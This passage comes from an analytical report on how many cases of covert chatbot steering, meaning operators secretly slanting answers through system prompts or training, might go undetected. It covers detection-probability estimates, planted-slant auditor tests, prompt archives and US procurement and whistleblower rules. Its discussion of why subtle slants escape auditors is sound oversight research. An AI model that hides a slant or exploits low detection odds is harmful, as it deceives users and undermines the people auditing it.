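Criminologists have also considered whether known cases are mostly the clumsy ones. Studies had often found that young offenders score below average on intelligence tests. According to the "differential detection" hypothesis, this might be an illusion, because more intelligent offenders avoid being caught and so never enter the statistics.

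Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether young offenders who avoid detection are cleverer than those who get caught. They studied 13-year-olds from a long-running study of children in Dunedin, New Zealand, comparing those the police had caught with those who admitted to equally frequent and serious offences but had no police record. The average IQs of the two groups did not differ significantly, and both were below the average of children who had not offended.

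The result can't rule out a modest difference, and it may not apply to adults, because a 13-year-old shoplifter has less opportunity to plan than an adult who commits fraud. Later studies, mostly of older people, found more support for the hypothesis. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used a large survey that followed American teenagers into adulthood, and found that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to have avoided arrest. Using data from the same survey, Yun, Cheong and Walsh (2013) found that delinquents who did worse at school were more likely to be arrested, after allowing for their self-control.

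Intelligence might also help people avoid conviction after an arrest. Oleson and Chappell asked 465 people with high IQs and 756 with average IQs about violent crimes they had committed. The high-IQ group reported more crimes and more arrests, but fewer convictions. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusual, so the survey is weaker evidence than a study that follows a whole sample over time.

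Different people also commit different crimes. In *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest Using a Differential Offenses Hypothesis*, Altikriti (2022) found that the link between cognitive ability and arrest ran in opposite directions for aggressive and property offences. Researchers who group all crimes together can therefore miss part of the relationship, or mistake a difference in what people did for a difference in how well they hid it.

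On balance, the criminology suggests that ability helps offenders escape detection, though not every study finds this. This evidence is also only loosely related to AI steering. IQ measures a person, whereas the detection of steering depends on how visible the change is, and even a very able engineer can write a crude system prompt when in a hurry.

The medical trials are a closer comparison, because they show what kinds of fabrication a reader can catch with and without the underlying data. Carlisle judged three trials fatally flawed without seeing a spreadsheet, and all three had glaring faults. One reported 32 percentages that all came from even numbers of patients, another had miscalculated 21 of its 23 probability values, and the third had copied material, including graphs, from a published article. With spreadsheets, Carlisle found 40 more fatally flawed trials. Bramley and colleagues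 looked for other features that might identify the bad trials, such as the number of authors or trial size, and found none reliable. So in this field, the cases found through ordinary reading were unusually clumsy, and there were many others.

Detection also depends on who has a reason to look. In the fraud study, the estimated detection probability for securities fraud was 0.47 at large companies but 0.29 at smaller ones. Dyck and colleagues think the main reason is that lawyers earn more from suing a large company, and nothing suggests that the small companies were better at hiding fraud. Similarly, journalists and rivals watch Grok more closely than an obscure shopping assistant.

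### Which methods could work for AI steering?

The most promising method is a deeper second look. An inspector could choose AI products at random, read their system prompts, examine how their operators had adapted the models, and compare the findings with what was already public. Redact's reading of WhatsApp's help pages was a small version of this. It covered every linked page, not just the suspicious ones, but only for one company. To estimate how common steering is, the inspector would need to sample many companies and have the right to see what they don't publish. As with the hospital records, the inspector would still miss anything nobody wrote down or kept.

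Outsiders can do part of this without permission if they save chatbots' answers now. The backdated options came to light because records of the dates and prices still existed, and a large archive of answers would let researchers apply tests that nobody has thought of yet. Cen and colleagues collected one such archive of election answers.

Planted-slant tests are also workable, and they measure an auditor's detection probability directly, though only for slants like the planted ones.

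Capture-recapture needs only lists of cases, so anyone could try it today. Comparing the incident databases, the obvious choice, would bias the estimate downwards because they draw on much the same news coverage. Sources that find cases in different ways, such as leaked prompts, statistical audits and reports from employees, would be better. Even these would all tend to miss the same subtle cases, so the result would be at best a minimum.

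People who build AI products could be surveyed anonymously, but this would work less well than surveying athletes about doping. Many employees may know about the same case, so the survey would count the people who know of a case rather than the number of cases. Employees might also disagree about what counts as steering, whereas athletes have a published list of banned substances.

Covert steering would also be harder to estimate if it were rare. If 5% of 500 surveyed engineers had covertly steered a model, the 95% interval from the birthday method would run from about zero to 10%. If a tenth of the engineers also clicked at random, the expected estimate would rise from 5% to 9.5%, because random answers pull the result towards 50%. Random clicking hardly matters when the true figure is close to half, as it may have been at the Pan-Arab Games.

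A sudden rise in scrutiny would be informative if it didn't result from suspicion of the operators themselves, but researchers can't arrange one. Andersen's clients came under suspicion because of something their auditor had done. The scandals at xAI are not comparable, because people examined Grok more closely after they began to suspect it. The nearest equivalent would be a leak at a firm that stores system prompts for many operators. It would expose all of them at once, whether or not they had done anything wrong, and researchers could compare the steering found among them with the steering known at similar companies. A law requiring operators to publish their prompts would be less useful, because they would have time to rewrite them first.

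## Can the number of undetected cases be estimated?

The estimated number of undetected cases can depend heavily on whether a case means a decision to steer, an affected product, a slanted answer, or a person influenced. A single decision can affect many products, slant millions of answers, and influence thousands of people or nobody.

Suppose ten companies have each decided to steer a model covertly. One put a political instruction into a public chatbot, which gave slanted answers to 100,000 people before users exposed the instruction later that day. The other nine supply shopping assistants that favour a sponsor. Each assistant runs on five websites, has 10,000 customers and has given them 1,000 slanted answers a day for a year without anyone noticing. Suppose also that the political answers influenced 1% of the people who received them and the shopping advice influenced 14%.

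| Unit | Known | Undetected | Undetected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to steer | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Affected products | 1 | 45 | 98% |
| Slanted answers | 100,000 | 3,285,000 | 97% |
| People who received one | 100,000 | 90,000 | 47% |
| People influenced | 1,000 | 12,600 | 93% |

These numbers are all invented, though 14% is close to the effect of the subtle chatbot in the book experiment. Slightly more than half of the problem is known if we count people who received a slanted answer, but almost none of it is known if we count answers.

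Incident databases don't resolve the question, because their entries cover very different numbers of cases. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database on harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. Their software estimated that those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations, because some entries described one person and others summarised reports about many.

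They recommend deciding in advance what to count, using a question that names a group, an opportunity for harm, a countable event and a period. For covert steering, the question might be: "How many decisions to covertly steer AI products that the American public could use took effect in 2026?"

The estimates below count decisions, because investigators can use documents to show that a decision was made, and a law can forbid it. The number of people influenced would be a better measure of harm, but it depends on how persuasive each slant is, which varied widely between the experiments.

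### A two-group estimate

Crude and subtle cases have very different chances of discovery, so it makes sense to estimate them separately and add the results:

N = n_c ÷ d_c + n_s ÷ d_s

N is the total number of cases. n_c and n_s are the numbers of publicly known crude and subtle cases, and d_c and d_s are their detection probabilities. If each crude case has an 80% chance of discovery, eight known crude cases suggest that about ten exist, since 80% of ten is eight.

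Suppose the public knows of eight crude cases and one subtle one, and that d_c is 0.8. These inputs and all the values of d_s in the table are illustrative.

| Detection probability of a subtle case | Crude cases | Subtle cases | Total | Undetected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 55% |
| 5% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70% |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 110 | 92% |

Every row has the same nine known cases, yet the undetected share ranges from a third to more than nine-tenths. Almost all of the difference comes from the one subtle case. Halving the detection probability of crude cases to 0.4 would add only ten cases to the total.

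The result therefore depends heavily on how a researcher classifies each case. The WhatsApp notes, for example, had subtle effects but were discovered because anyone could read them. Moving one such case from the crude group to the subtle group would raise the total in the last row from 110 to about 209.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if researchers somehow knew that d_s was exactly 5%, one discovery would be compatible with a single subtle case that happened to come out, or with as many as 93 cases of which the public was unlucky enough to learn of only one. (With more than 93, the chance of so few discoveries drops below 5%.)

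If the public knew of no subtle cases, the formula would put their number at zero, whatever the value of d_s. But if each subtle case has a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering none of N cases is 0.95ᴺ, which drops below 5% when N reaches about 60. The conventional 95% upper limit would therefore be about 60 cases, although zero would fit the record best.

d_s has to be an average over all subtle cases, including the unknown ones. Suppose that 50 subtle cases each have a 10% chance of discovery and another 50 each have a 0.1% chance. About five would become known, nearly all from the first group. A researcher who studied those five would estimate a detection probability of about 10% and a total of about 50 subtle cases, half the true number.

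Planted-slant tests measure only part of d_s, which is how often auditors find a slant in a model they have already decided to examine. In AuditBench, they found it in about 35% of runs with ordinary chat. If auditors examined one product in ten and could prove intent in half the cases they found, the detection probability would be 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.5, or just under 2%. The 0.1 and 0.5 are guesses, and nobody has measured either.

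By one estimate, about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Applying that rate to the nine known cases would give a total of 27, but it may not apply to chatbots, because large listed companies have to publish accounts and pay an outside firm to check them, and most chatbots face no such scrutiny. Chao's formula doesn't require guessing a detection probability, but it gives only a minimum.

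### Why silence settles so little

The number of subtle cases that become known depends on how many products companies steer and on how often somebody finds out. Suppose that there are 10,000 AI products and that the public knows of one subtle case. Very different situations would lead us to expect exactly that:

| Share of products steered subtly | Steered products | Detection probability | Expected number of known cases |
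|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. From the record of known cases, we can estimate the product of frequency and detection probability, but not either number alone. A longer record of the same kind wouldn't let us separate them. After 50 years we might know very precisely that one case a year comes to light, but all three rows would still fit that rate.

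Some people argue that we would have heard about subtle steering if it were common, but they are assuming that it is likely to be detected. Others assume that steering is frequent when they argue that so few known cases must mean many hidden ones. Either group could be right, but the record of known cases doesn't support either assumption.

If the probability of detecting each case is known, finding no cases is evidence about how many exist, and the evidence for a low number is stronger when that probability is higher. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there is one subtle case or 100, then learns that none has been discovered. If each case had a 5% chance of discovery, 100 cases would almost certainly have produced at least one discovery, so the probability that there are 100 falls from 50% to 0.6%. If each had only a 0.1% chance, it falls only to 48%.

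A rise in known cases would be hard to interpret for similar reasons. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people notice and report problems, how widely AI systems are used, and how often each use does harm. Known cases of steering could double simply because twice as many companies had launched a chatbot.

### How common is subtle steering likely to be?

Since the record can't separate frequency from detection, people have to fall back on what they know about motives and opportunities.

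Operators have a clear commercial motive for covert steering, since adding a sentence to a system prompt costs almost nothing and can win sales for a sponsor. Operators also far outnumber developers, and most are too obscure for journalists to watch.

Motives can also be political, since some owners have strong views and governments can pressure companies. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. The refusals may not be deliberate, since a model could have picked them up from censored text. But a company that wants to do business in those leaders' countries has little reason to remove them.

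There is also a strong case for a low total, starting with the cost of exposure. On average, steering is profitable only if the gain exceeds the loss from a scandal multiplied by the chance of one. Suppose a small tilt would earn a large developer $1 million and exposure would cost it $1 billion. A 0.1% chance of exposure would cancel the gain. A small shopping site that could earn $50,000 and lose $500,000 would be deterred only if it expected at least a 10% chance of exposure. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a low chance of detection deters large companies much more than small ones. Frequency and detection are also linked, since steering is most tempting where it is hardest to detect.

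A secret gets harder to keep as more people share it. If each person who knows about a case has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, a secret shared by three people has a 74% chance of lasting five years, while one shared by 50 has less than a 1% chance. Retraining a leading model usually involves many people, so a deliberate slant introduced that way should eventually leak, unless most of those people don't know its purpose. An edit to a system prompt may involve only one person, as xAI said of the February 2025 change to Grok.

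Companies can also often get most of what they want openly. In the book experiment, people using the persuasive chatbot chose sponsored books about nine-tenths as often when labels disclosed the sponsorship as when it was hidden. A company in that position has little to gain from hiding it. Secrecy seems to offer little political benefit either, given how little eight weeks of stealth persuasion achieved.

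System prompts are not very secure, and Kröger and Barkett mention a line of research on reconstructing them from a model's answers. If many popular chatbots had secret instructions to favour someone in their prompts, people who extract prompts for fun or for research would probably have found more of them by now. This argument is weaker for obscure products and doesn't apply to slants that come from training.

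Long-lasting political steering by a large developer seems fairly unlikely, because the company has a lot to lose, many employees and many critics. Commercial steering by small operators seems much more likely, because they profit directly from each sale, few people need to know, and hardly anyone audits them. If so, the known cases, most of which concern Grok and politics, are a poor sample of covert steering.

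None of this is enough to estimate the number of undetected cases. If d_s could be anywhere between 1% and 30%, one known subtle case is compatible with a total of anywhere from one to about 470. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the range is wider than a hundredfold, as it is here.

### What would supply the missing numbers?

Better data would have to come from outside the list of known cases. Governments proposed or adopted several relevant measures in 2025 and 2026, mostly for other purposes.

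#### Making companies disclose their prompts

The rule that comes closest to prohibiting covert steering is a US government purchasing policy, set out in "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A secret preference for a sponsor's hotel would not obviously count as ideological, although the order also requires models to be truthful.

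The memo requires every vendor to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. None of these has to include the system prompt. If an agency thinks the planned use calls for more disclosure, it may ask for further information, such as system prompts, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes that were made by a reseller or to comply with another government's rules.

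This information goes to the agency, so outsiders could not use it to count cases. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo also exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have begun to apply it, for example in the Department of Energy's (2026) guidance for its own purchases.

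Proposals to inform ordinary users would require different information. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) compares state and federal chatbot bills and finds that "transparency" means telling users that they are talking to an AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. The published information might reveal a strange choice of news sources, but not an instruction that an operator added later.

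A law that made operators publish their prompts, as xAI did voluntarily, would let researchers read a random sample and estimate how many contain steering instructions. It would have to cover past versions too, because operators could otherwise remove those instructions before publishing. It would still miss slants from training or from retrieved documents.

#### Inspecting products at random

Random inspections would solve the identification problem directly. Suppose inspectors examined 300 of the 10,000 products, chosen at random, and found covert steering in six. The estimate would be 2%, or about 200 steered products, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 430. If the public had already known of nine, the overall detection probability would be about 4.5%. Finding none in 300 would put the upper limit at about 1% of products.

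Inspectors would need to correct for the cases they miss. If they recognised only 80% of steered products, six discoveries would give an estimate of 250.

The nearest thing to an inspection power is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government. Its June 2026 draft banned contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts or any other configuration, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). This covers nearly every point where a slant can enter. The draft also let the government test models for bias without revealing its questions or methods, so that a company could not prepare a model for the test.

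*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that technology companies had several objections, including to the draft's "unbiased AI principles". The final version is much weaker on this point. It no longer bans embedding partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

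The government kept the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. This requirement is useful for accidental bias, but a company that had introduced a slant on purpose would have to report itself. The requirement also wouldn't cover a slant that was present when the contract began, because it would not be a change.

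The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It applies only when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature. A chatbot's public version may have a different system prompt from the government's version, so a clean result for the government's version would be weak evidence about the public one.

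Automated tests also examine answers rather than records, so they can miss steering on narrow topics and have trouble showing intent. Inspectors would need documents to establish either. But the budget office's memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The GSA's June draft said contractors need not hand over weights, source code or trade secrets. Companies have good reasons to protect these, but the exemption also makes slants introduced in training harder to investigate.

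#### Keeping old answers

To be useful for later re-examination, an archive of chatbot answers would have to record each full answer with its date, the product and the exact question. It would also have to cover many ordinary subjects as well as elections.

The before-and-after test by Kröger and Barkett also worked on the long system prompt of a real product, Grok 4. It detected all 37 altered versions and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where nothing had changed. But an archive doesn't remove the baseline problem. If a company slanted the product before its release, the test might raise an alarm only when the company removed the slant. An archive would also miss slants that appear only for certain users, unless the people collecting the answers posed as those users.

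The GSA's June draft would have made baselines easier to collect. Contractors would have had to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and provide access to its successor during that time, so that agencies could compare the two. However, Letson and colleagues note that the draft also required contractors to securely delete government data, which it defined to include the model's answers, at the end of a contract. There are obvious privacy reasons for this, but an agency would have to keep its own copy of anything it might want to re-examine.

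#### Protecting insiders

Employees may risk a lot by revealing a company's intent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

Existing whistleblower protections mostly cover much larger dangers than a slanted chatbot. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects.

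The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employer that punished them for reporting would have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

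Whether the bill would cover covert steering depends on whether the steering is illegal. An employee who reported a hidden sponsorship might reasonably believe that it deceived consumers in breach of federal law. The claim would be weaker for a slight tilt towards the owner's favourite politician, which may be lawful and is hardly a specific danger to public safety. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the FTC asked for comments in July on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. If the agency decided that some hidden political slants are deceptive, more employees could reasonably believe that they were reporting a violation.

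The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employee's own managers, but it doesn't list journalists, so a report might stop a case of steering without making it public. Insiders also help little when only one person knows, or when everyone involved thinks the practice is normal marketing. Insider reports would raise the probability of detection by an unknown amount, so on their own they would reveal more cases without showing how many remain undetected.

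#### Testing the auditors

A government that tests models for bias could also measure how often its tests detect it. For example, the GSA could ask a contractor to prepare 20 copies of a model, ten of them with a known slant, and mix them in with the models it was already assessing. If its automated assessment flagged four of the ten slanted copies and one of the ten clean ones, the GSA would have a rough detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It could then correct its results for real products, much as the random inspectors would. Ten slanted copies are too few for a precise estimate, since detecting four of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

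The staff running the assessment should not know about the test, because people look harder when they expect to find something. The planted slants should resemble what a real operator might want, such as a preference for one supplier in answers about office equipment. The detection rate for praise of a political party would be a poor guide to the detection rate for that kind of slant.

Such a test covers only what happens once somebody examines a product. To measure how often users, journalists and auditors together catch a slant, researchers would have to plant one in a product that people really use. They would then be covertly steering the public themselves, so they would need users who had agreed in advance to some undisclosed manipulation, as participants in the book experiment in effect did. These users may be more suspicious than ordinary customers, which would make the measured detection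 probability too high and the estimate of undetected cases too low.
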